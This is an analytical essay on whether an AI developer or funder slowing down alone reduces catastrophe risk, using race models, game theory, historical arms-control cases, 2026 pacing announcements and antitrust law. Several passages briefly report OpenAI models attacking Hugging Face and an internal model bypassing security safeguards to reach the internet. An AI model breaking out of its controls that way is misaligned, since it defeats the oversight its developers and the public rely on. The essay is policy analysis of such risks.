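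In their model, chance gives each team a capability between zero and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down:

score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

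Take two teams that know nothing about either team's capability and choose the same level of safety, so that each wins half the time. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε. The team stops cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss:

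(ε ÷ μ) × *s* × *e* = ε ÷ 2

*s* = μ ÷ (2 × *e*), up to a maximum of 1

If μ and *e* are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half. The race then ends in disaster half the time, even though both teams would be better off if both took full precautions.

With *n* teams, *n* replaces the 2 in these equations. Each team is less likely to win, so it loses less by making its own victory more dangerous, and it cuts its precautions further.

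Information changes the result too. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. If every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it must give up enough safety to keep the second from overtaking it. Its safety level is its lead divided by *e*, so a close race is a dangerous one. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these risks of disaster for *e* = 1 and μ = 2, meaning that capability can affect the score twice as much as safety:

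| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now sell their models and publish test scores, so the last column probably fits today best.

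When one team leaves, risk falls in every column of the table. A single remaining team has nobody to race against, so it takes full precautions. Risk can instead rise when capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 6, risk is 3.1% with three teams and 3.7% with two, because only weak teams skimp on precautions and a weak team is more likely to win against fewer rivals.

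The table averages over which team leaves, but with full information the change in risk depends heavily on which team it is. Applied to three teams, the rule about the leader's safety gives a risk of 53%. This falls to 19% if the second-placed team leaves, because the leader is then much further ahead of its nearest rival. If the leader itself leaves in the hope of calming the race, risk stays at 53%, because the second team takes over with a lead that is, on average, just as small as the old one. Risk also stays at 53% if the weakest team leaves.

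The model assumes every team is equally careful, so it has no composition effect. It also does not represent time, so it gives no value to a delay. It does show that a rival's risk can change when competition changes. In the earlier example, the careful developer's withdrawal would lower overall risk even without any delay if the reckless developer, under less pressure, cut its own risk from 20% to below 16.7%. Friendlier relations could reduce risk more than a withdrawal. In the three-team race with full information, halving enmity reduces risk from 53% to 32%, while removing a randomly chosen team reduces it to 42%.

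### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes another danger of acting alone, which arises when any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone. In 1859, for example, Thomas Austin introduced wild rabbits to Australia, as many other Australians could have done. He expected little harm, but the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

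Suppose a step is in fact dangerous, and each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them takes it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If five actors each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With twenty actors it is 88%. None of them needs to be selfish or unusually careless. The most optimistic actor decides for everybody, and in a large group that actor's estimate is usually too high.

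The 41% figure could be too high for AI developers, because they study much of the same evidence, so their errors are not independent. If they always erred together, the chance that at least one errs would stay at 10%. The figure could also be too low, because a developer that earns money from going ahead may have more than a 10% chance of convincing itself to do so.

These numbers are a stronger argument against going ahead than against holding back. If one of five developers wrongly judges a safe step dangerous, the other four can still take it. The world loses the benefit only if all five make the same mistake. If each has an independent 10% chance of error, the probability of that is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

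Bostrom and colleagues conclude that such actors should require more than a favourable estimate before they proceed. Under their assumptions, one of two actors should go ahead only if it estimates the benefit at more than 0.54 times the typical size of its errors. For one of four, the estimate should exceed the size of a typical error. Alternatively, the group can vote or agree to wait, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety at a conference the next year.

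"The Unilateralist's Curse" calls the general rule the principle of conformity. The rule applies better to people who found or finance a new AI developer, because a single group can do that without anyone's agreement and everyone else has to live with the extra competition. Despite its name, the principle is not an argument against a funder that withholds its money alone, because other funders can carry on.

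An actor that can stop everyone is the exception. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any member of a group can block a project, as each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. If frontier AI needed parts from five suppliers, each the only maker of its part, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the work too dangerous, there would be a 41% chance of at least one stopping it by mistake.

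ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, comes closest to having a veto. No ordinary investor or foundation has one, because others can easily replace its money. ASML therefore has more reason than a foundation to consult others before it refuses to sell, though a mistaken refusal would be easier to correct than a developer's mistake. ASML could resume deliveries, whereas a developer may be unable to recall a dangerous system that has copied itself elsewhere.

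### Handing the lead to someone worse

Scott Alexander stated the arms-race objection on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in a post that Grace answered in December 2022. He imagined safety advocates shaming AI companies as environmentalists shame oil companies. This would most hurt the companies most capable of shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook and Salesforce, which cared less about safety. If American law slowed them all, it would pass to China. He described the choice as one between superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048.

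Alexander made up these dates, but they can still serve as a test. Suppose the risk is 10% with OpenAI in 2040 and would be 20% with Facebook in 2040. Safety research lowers the Facebook risk by 5% a year, while other dangers add 0.1 percentage points a year. By 2044 the total for Facebook is 16.7%, so OpenAI in 2040 is still safer. Facebook becomes safer only after a delay of about 17 years. Alexander allows for this possibility, noting that if the real dates were 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might transform safety research.

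The weak point of his argument is the ranking of developers. Anyone who relied on that ranking in 2022 would have counted OpenAI as careful, four years before its models attacked Hugging Face. Salesforce, one of the two careless successors, is not among today's five American frontier developers. An actor that keeps funding a developer for being more careful than its likely successor has to judge both correctly years in advance.

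Alexander also warns that hostility would make safety researchers lose their good relations with the companies, including access to the newest models, and would turn other AI researchers against them. These are consequences of a public campaign, and a foundation that quietly declines a grant application would face few of them.

Anthropic's founders made a similar bet with a company instead of a grant. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he had worried since about 2016 about whether to work on AI at all. He came to think that the danger depends heavily on how people build the technology. He reasoned that many others could build it anyway, so a careful company could make the whole industry safer by publishing its safety methods and setting an example that rivals would have to match. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

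His main example is recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In terms of the earlier example, he is claiming that a careful leader also lowers the reckless developer's 20%. If so, the composition effect of the careful leader's withdrawal is larger than 3 points, because the rival would take the lead and also feel less pressure to be careful.

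Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy on balance, but he is judging his own company, and companies can be interested in a practice without adopting it. *Racing to the Precipice* supports the opposite view, since adding a team usually raises the risk if that team is no more careful than the rest. Anthropic lowers the risk only if its care and its influence on rivals outweigh the added competition and speed.

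He also rejects stopping because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This belief shapes what Anthropic will do alone. In his previous essay, from September, Amodei committed the company to admitting outside evaluators whether or not rivals did, but he left shared limits on the pace of progress to coordination among companies and governments. Admitting evaluators reduces a developer's lead only a little, while slowing down could reduce it a great deal.

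Some people who want to prohibit superintelligence share this objection. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, which campaigns for such a prohibition, oppose a ban on new data centres in the United States alone, calling it "unilateral disarmament". They argue that China would have no reason to stop, and that American companies would build abroad or get more out of the data centres they already have. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model equal to GPT-2, an early OpenAI system, has fallen from about $43,000 to about $73.

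Leahy and Alfour prefer international agreements that take effect only once a critical mass of countries has joined, but they also think it would be good for a country to ban superintelligence by itself. They see no contradiction, because they consider superintelligence uncontrollable and therefore a threat to whoever builds it, so in their view a country loses nothing worth having by giving it up. Data centres and current AI systems, by contrast, bring real military, scientific and economic power, so a country that gives up data centres loses something its rivals will still have.

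How much an actor loses by cutting funding alone depends on what the money would have bought. A government or developer that cuts funding for the data centres behind the whole AI industry gives up a lot of useful capacity. It would give up much less if it could cut only the final steps towards uncontrollable systems, but much of the spending on capabilities research supports both those steps and useful capacity.

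### Whether the race is an arms race

Grace's reply starts with a simple game in which each of two players either builds or holds back. A player that builds loses one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player that builds alone also takes ten units from the other, so building is the better choice whatever the rival does. Grace then changes the game so that any building may destroy everything, in which case each player loses ten units. The table gives one player's average payoffs. If both players hold back, each gets zero.

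| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Build alone | Build when the rival builds | Hold back when the rival builds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 | −1 | −10 | Always build |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | Do what the rival does |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 | Never build |

If the chance of disaster is 50%, neither player gains by building first, so both can hold back and a race is not inevitable. With the same payoffs, a player gains by building alone only if the chance is below 45%, but once its rival is building, it gains by building too as long as the chance is below 90%.

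Someone who puts the risk at 20% would therefore still be in an arms race. But Grace chose the numbers for illustration and says extinction is really more than ten times as bad as the cost of the research. If extinction is counted as a loss of 100 units, building alone is worthwhile only when the chance of disaster is below about 8%, and a player who puts the risk at 20% should hold back as long as the rival does too.

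However, the threshold for building against an active rival stays at 90%, and this is the threshold that matters for unilateral defunding. Once the rival builds, disaster is equally likely whether one player builds or two, so a player who holds back gives up the prize without making anyone safer. The simple game undermines the claim that everyone must race, but gives little support for one actor stopping while the others continue.

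Grace has a more detailed model that does support such an actor in some cases. Each side divides its effort between capabilities and safety, and part of its safety work also protects the other side. In her example, AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts everything into capabilities and is somewhat more likely than the cautious side to misuse a victory. The cautious side has a 50% chance of winning if it also puts everything into capabilities, and no chance if it puts everything into safety.

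Even so, its best choice is to put everything into safety and lose. Half of its safety work carries over to the rival, which then wins with half of full protection instead of none. Grace finds this is worth more than an even chance of winning without any protection. She warns that the model probably isn't very good and that plausible changes to the inputs change which choice is best, but it still refutes any simple rule in favour of racing.

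This reduces the disagreement with Amodei to a question of fact. He thinks a careful developer makes its rivals safer mainly by leading them. In Grace's case, the rivals lead and the careful developer makes them safer by giving them safety research. The withdrawal in the earlier example is worthwhile if less competition or borrowed safety methods lower the reckless developer's risk enough. Neither Amodei nor Grace has measured how much rivals borrow. Grace's case also requires the cautious side to put its resources into safety research, because its rivals have nothing to borrow if it merely stops spending.

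### Paying for influence

An actor that withdraws may also lose its influence over how a developer behaves. Two funders who feared AI have paid developers partly to gain that influence.

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), OpenAI worked mostly on advancing technical AI research. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other member. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

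Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, not from the work the money paid for. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on events than groups working only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whether the partnership had led to concrete changes at OpenAI. It gave no estimate of how much the grant might speed up capabilities research.

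The earlier figures suggest how much acceleration such influence could justify. Suppose OpenAI had a 25% chance of leading, and the board seat made a disaster under its leadership 0.1 percentage points less likely. Total risk would fall by 0.025 percentage points, as much as ten days of delay would achieve. The grant would then be worthwhile if it brought dangerous systems forward by less than ten days. A seat that changed anything important could easily reduce risk by that much, but one that changed nothing would not justify any acceleration.

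Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the grant money meant little to OpenAI, the company must have been getting something else, which he took to be Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as a safety project. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. An endorsement could help a developer recruit people who care about safety, and those recruits might speed up its capabilities research as well as make it more careful.

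Open Philanthropy also had personal ties to the people it was judging. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties do not show that the grant was a mistake, but a funder that funds a developer for being more careful than its rivals needs to judge them all impartially, which is harder when it has friends at one of them.

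Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad in itself. But he thought OpenAI had also set important precedents, and was probably more concerned about AI risk than whatever company would have taken its place. He said it was highly debatable whether OpenAI had done harm, and stressed that the grant had bought a role in its early decisions. He gave no example of a decision that had changed as a result, so outsiders have little evidence to use in the calculation above.

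Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, followed a similar strategy as an investor. He was an early backer and board member of DeepMind, and he led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. In 2023 he told Semafor that he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*). He already had doubts when he invested in Anthropic. He was glad to see a developer focused on safety, but he called its creation "proliferation" because another competitor might speed up the race.

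Displacing careless investors from one AI company doesn't necessarily keep their money out of AI. If other investors would have funded Anthropic anyway, Tallinn's money did little to speed it up. But the investors he displaced kept their money and could invest it in another AI developer. The total available for capabilities research might then have grown by the amount he invested, and some of the increase might have gone to less careful companies.

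By 2023 Tallinn thought the strategy had failed. An organisation he had co-founded issued an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and he was disappointed that Anthropic and the other developers he had funded did not sign it. Anthropic told Semafor that its policy was not to sign petitions. Tallinn still considered it the most safety-conscious developer, but he was no longer sure that anyone should be building such systems. He wanted governments to limit the computing power used to train them.

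In a 2026 interview on the podcast Manifold, he praised Anthropic for delaying the release of its Mythos model and said he had played no direct part in the decision. He explained that individual stakeholders have had less of a voice as the company has grown, and that events move so fast that they are hard to follow from outside the San Francisco area. He described the leading companies as having been in a "cutthroat" race until then.

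His experience weakens the common argument that staying invested preserves influence over a developer. That influence is most valuable when dangerous systems are close, but by then the company may have so many other backers that an early investor has little say. An investor should therefore count only the influence it expects to have at that stage. Developers would lose more influence than investors by withdrawing. Rivals pay attention to Anthropic because it competes with them for staff and customers, and it would lose much of its influence on them if it stopped building frontier models.

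## Whether others follow one actor's restraint

By the earlier estimates, a foundation that withdraws $50 million a year delays AI progress by about five and a half hours over five years. If its withdrawal also had a 1% chance of leading all five frontier developers to postpone their research by six weeks, that would add ten hours to the expected delay. A small funder may therefore affect AI progress more by influencing other people's decisions than by withdrawing its money. But a 1% chance of provoking the developers to speed up by six weeks would more than cancel the direct effect.

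### Ways of holding back

An actor can hold back regardless of what others do (unconditional restraint) or commit to holding back only if named others do too (conditional restraint). An actor that makes a conditional offer gives up nothing if nobody accepts, but each side may wait forever for the other. Unconditional restraint starts at once, but rivals benefit whether or not they hold back too.

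During the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed something in between, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side announces a small step, explains that it is meant to reduce tension, and invites the other to reciprocate in a way it chooses. The first side then takes the step on schedule, without waiting for a promise, and makes it easy to check. It keeps enough weapons to defend itself. If the other side reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If the other side takes advantage, the first side answers in kind and later tries again.

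Osgood's method depends on the rival preferring mutual restraint to mutual competition. Whether AI developers do is partly a question about their profits.

### When two racing firms would rather slow down

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can watch and answer each other. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. As long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold, there is no risk. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. Until then:

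profit of firm *i* = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

A firm gains from its own progress at rate α and loses from its rival's at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

In the simplest case, the hazard λ (the chance of disaster per year, roughly) is the same at any distance above the threshold. Suppose the firms start level, exactly at the threshold. They can pace, meaning that both advance at speed *g* and stay safe, or they can both race. If *r* is the rate at which they discount future profits, the present value of each firm's profits, as a multiple of its current yearly profit, is:

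both pace: 1 ÷ [*r* − *g*(α − β)]

both race: 1 ÷ [*r* − (α − β) + λ]

Joint pacing does at least as well when the hazard λ is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). If *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.1, the hazard must be at least 0.05, or about a 5% chance of disaster a year.

Whether a firm will pace depends on what it expects its rival to do. The table uses the same *g*, with α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and *r* = 0.2, all chosen for illustration.

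| What the firm and its rival do | Hazard 0.03 | Hazard 0.10 | Hazard 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 7.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Both pace | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| The firm races, the rival paces forever | 33.3 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| The firm paces forever, the rival races | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

At a hazard of 0.10, both firms do better if both pace than if both race. But if one firm promises to pace forever, its rival earns 10.0 by racing and only 6.7 by pacing, so the rival races. If the first firm will instead pace only until its rival races, racing leads to a joint race worth 5.0 to the rival, so the rival does better by pacing.

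It works only if each firm believes the other will hold back. A firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens gets 5.0 by racing and 2.9 by pacing. Both pacing and racing are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), here 0.05, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
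- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, here 0.15, both are equilibria.
- Above 0.15, pacing is an equilibrium, and racing in every situation no longer is.

In the highest hazard range, a firm earns more by matching even a rival that always paces than by racing past it. At a hazard of 0.20, it earns 6.7 by pacing and 5.0 by racing. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, to 0.02 and 0.06 when *g* is 0.8.

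The results are less encouraging if capabilities are already far above the threshold, because pausing then leaves the firms exposed to disaster while they wait. With the same numbers and a hazard of 0.10, two level firms would pause together only if safety could catch up within about 2.3 years, because with a longer wait they would earn more by racing.

The hazard needed may also be much higher for real AI companies. If profits would double every year in a joint race, α − β is about 0.69, and pacing beats racing only when the chance of disaster within a year is about 29% or more. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, though nobody expects that to last. But the model includes only lost profits, and the people who run these companies would presumably also care about the harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that any such concern makes pacing easier to sustain.

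### What a firm gains by pausing alone

A firm with a lead can make everyone safer for a while by slowing down, because the more capable firm determines the risk. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is exactly at the safety threshold, with its rival slightly behind, and it slows to the speed of safety research until the rival catches up. If the rival then slows too, the race ends safely. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short safe period, and its payoff is about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start. Even this small loss is enough to stop a profit-maximising firm from slowing down when it expects its rival to keep racing.

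A firm that pauses when level with its rival is partly protected by the rival's self-interest. The rival may not stop, but it now determines the risk alone, and a disaster would end its profits too, so it has a reason to be careful. Fudenberg and Koh apply this reasoning backwards through the game to find a minimum payoff that each firm can secure. Firms would get less than that minimum if disaster were very likely, so the minimum also limits how likely disaster can be in any equilibrium. This limit holds only if safety research advances at more than half the maximum speed of capabilities and firms discount the future heavily (*r* above α).

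Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model internally and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the progress. A firm can then race unnoticed and gain a lead that lasts after the rival finds out. With the numbers in the table, pacing can be sustained with a delay of up to about four years at a hazard of 0.10, but only about eight months at 0.06.

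Fudenberg and Koh point out that placing outside evaluators inside each company would shorten that delay. But they assume that an AI model creates no risk until its developer deploys it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved unreleased OpenAI models, so secrecy is probably more dangerous than it is in their analysis.

### Rivals that do more when one does less

Other theory suggests that rivals may respond to restraint by doing more of what it was meant to reduce. The economist Michael Hoel studied this for pollution in *Global Environmental Problems* (1991). Two countries emit a gas that harms both. If one cuts its emissions out of concern for the other, the harm from each further tonne falls, so the other country emits somewhat more. The share of the cut that it cancels is:

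offset = damage slope ÷ (damage slope + benefit slope)

The damage slope is how quickly the harm from an extra tonne rises as total emissions rise. The benefit slope is how quickly a country's gain from an extra tonne falls as it emits more. The offset is always below one, so total emissions still fall.

One country's early cut can raise total emissions when the two countries later negotiate. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each would emit 10 units without an agreement and 6 with one. Before the talks, the first country commits to cutting to 7, and the second would then emit 11 if the talks failed. The second country would now lose less from failed talks, so it might agree only to a deal in which the first emits 6 and it emits 8. Total emissions would then be 14, instead of the 12 the countries would have agreed to without the early cut.

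An AI developer could make the same mistake by giving up its lead before talks on a joint slowdown. A rival that already expects the developer to slow down has little reason to offer anything in return. Hoel's result is less of a problem for Osgood's method, in which the first step is small and later steps depend on the response. Hoel's result also matters little for a foundation, because frontier developers would give up almost nothing to get its grants back.

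In Hoel's theory, one side's restraint makes the other's activity less harmful and so more attractive, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, the rival expects its own acceleration to set off a race. A developer that wants others to follow therefore has to convince them that it will hold back, but not indefinitely if they race.

### Earlier first steps

Leo Szilárd's effort to keep nuclear research from Germany failed at first. In early 1939 he asked colleagues in several countries to withhold their measurements, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and American physicists soon did the same. The effort succeeded in the United States in 1940, after the war had spread. The physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to which journal editors sent papers on uranium before printing them. Authors could have their papers dated and published later, so they lost less credit by waiting.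 The restraint worked among scientists who feared the same enemy and published in the same few journals. It did not stop anyone else's research, and it alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that papers on fission had disappeared from American journals and warned Stalin.

Nuclear testing allows a clearer comparison between stopping first and offering to stop if the other side does. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop and invited the United States and Britain to follow. Both went ahead with their planned tests. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from the end of October if the Soviet Union did too. After a last round of Soviet tests, all three countries stopped testing for nearly three years. Scientists from both sides had agreed in Geneva in the summer of 1958 that a monitoring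 network could detect most tests, which made a bargain easier to trust. But outsiders could not see preparations for new tests, and in September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with a large series it had prepared in advance.

Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without asking for anything in return. More than 100 countries eventually joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed the treaty, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, as Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The American decision made sense even if nobody followed, because the United States had nuclear weapons and its military saw little use for biological ones.

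George H. W. Bush's nuclear initiative of September 1991 came closest to Osgood's method. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from land bases abroad and from ships, and he invited the Soviet Union to take similar steps. Mikhail Gorbachev answered eight days later with comparable cuts. Both leaders had other reasons to act. The collapse of the Warsaw Pact had left many of the American weapons without a purpose, and an attempted coup in August had raised fears about who controlled the Soviet ones. There were no inspections, and outsiders never fully confirmed that Russia had completed its share.

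These cases support only a modest hope that others will follow. Rivals matched a first step when they already had their own reasons to take it, and they were more likely to keep to it when others could see what they did. Both conditions are weaker in AI development. A frontier model is worth far more to its developer than nuclear artillery shells were to the United States in 1991, and a training run is much harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear explosion.

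### The developers' record in 2026

Calling for restraint without anyone setting an example had already failed once. The 2023 open letter for a six-month pause gathered tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too, Felstead reports. A real pause would need major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop together under rules that everyone could check, according to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). They would also have to agree on what would start and end the pause, and who would decide. Anthropic said that pausing alone would mainly change who was in front. No such system of checks existed, so the offer did not immediately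 commit Anthropic to anything.

The letter from developers' employees, "Pacing the Frontier", followed on 28 July. Its first 1,200 or so signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask anyone to stop or pause. They also said that competition was too intense for any one company to slow down alone. That may be true, but it is also a convenient position for employees of companies that are not slowing down.

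OpenAI was the first of these companies to hold back some training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company disclosed in August that it had paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. Its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks, stayed on hold while smaller runs continued. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI stressed that it had not paused all research, training or products. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet. This may be a second delay or a continuation of the first. Either way, OpenAI was responding to its own security failures and did not make its restraint conditional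 on anyone else's.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and within nine hours the heads of three rival developers had endorsed it. Elon Musk of SpaceX did so after about an hour, followed by Altman and then Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who added that the details needed working out (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Endorsing an essay required little of them. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their proposal was a bid to have regulation written in their favour.

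Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators led OpenAI to take a matching step. Altman called the promise a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside assessors. Anthropic's promise fits Osgood's method well because it was public, required little sacrifice and was easy to copy. Admitting evaluators doesn't slow research by itself, but it could support later promises to slow down by making hidden progress easier to detect.

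Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it would delay pretraining its next model until at least January. He wanted to improve alignment and security, and no incident had prompted the delay, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Existing products stayed on sale. Lotz reports that Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make later models more capable.

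Neither step slows the field much unless others copy it. Anthropic accounts for about a quarter of the five American developers' research compute. If it had stopped all its capabilities research for six weeks and nobody had replaced that work, the delay would have been only about five days by the earlier rule of thumb. If all five had stopped, the delay would have been close to six weeks. If a new generation of models takes six months, the 14-day wait adds at most 8%, and probably less, because researchers can keep working with the previous model.

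Rivals kept releasing models while Anthropic waited. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked them second and third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). With rivals this close, Anthropic cannot slow the frontier for long by itself. But these releases are weak evidence of whether rivals will follow, because the developers must have done much of the training earlier and Anthropic had not yet announced its delay.

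Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether anyone else would do the same. On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz's account of the essay mentions no new delay. A week or so is too short to conclude that nobody will follow, since a developer may need months to change its training plans.

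The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic, which came within four months of each other, are weak evidence that one developer's restraint leads to another's. In his September essay, Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, so he was asking them to respond to the incident rather than to OpenAI's pause. If evidence of danger is what persuades developers, a funder without inside knowledge will persuade few of them by withdrawing, because they learn nothing new about their models from its decision. A developer that gives up revenue because of something it has found in its own systems is more convincing.

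Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence encourages rivals to race, even if they also copy its safety practices. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can still raise standards from second place. If he is right, Anthropic could slow down more than it has without losing all its influence over rivals.

### Amodei's conditions for a full pause

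Amodei distinguishes pacing from a pause. In the November essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". On 6 December he wrote that a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China" would be worth doing, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). His position changed less than it seems, because a pause that bound China would remove one of his main objections, that authoritarian states might get ahead.

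According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), Anthropic's CEO opposes a pause by the United States alone. He thinks a pause that includes China is very unlikely, especially for any length of time, but that governments should try to agree on one. He considers a slowdown more realistic, in which democracies restrict China's access to technology and China limits its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's control.

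China's foreign ministry replied by calling for a global framework based on broad consensus, but didn't commit China to any slowdown. Donald Trump has rejected a pause because he thinks it would help China, The News International reports. So neither government has accepted Amodei's conditions. Without China, he would let democracies slow down only as far as their companies' lead allows. Fudenberg and Koh's leader is in roughly the same position, because it can pace safely only until its rival catches up.

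### The antitrust obstacle

Competitors in the United States also face legal risk if they agree to slow down together. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn an agreement to limit output without considering the reasons for it. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a court might see a joint pause as an agreement to limit output.

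The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each decides for itself to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. A contract to pause together carries the most risk. In an intermediate design, each company would sign separately with the same auditor, who would test models and trigger pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a joint contract, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

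Courts might not accept safety as a defense in an antitrust case. The Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering. A court might treat catastrophic risk from AI differently, but a company that tested this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

The law therefore discourages the kind of restraint most likely to work in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Promises, checks and penalties for breaking away make joint pacing credible, but they are also good evidence of an agreement. An unconditional pause is legally safe but gives rivals the least reason to follow. A small public step with an invitation, as Osgood recommended, carries less legal risk than a contract but may still lead to a lawsuit. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports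 that subscribers sued the four companies in September over an alleged agreement to slow development.

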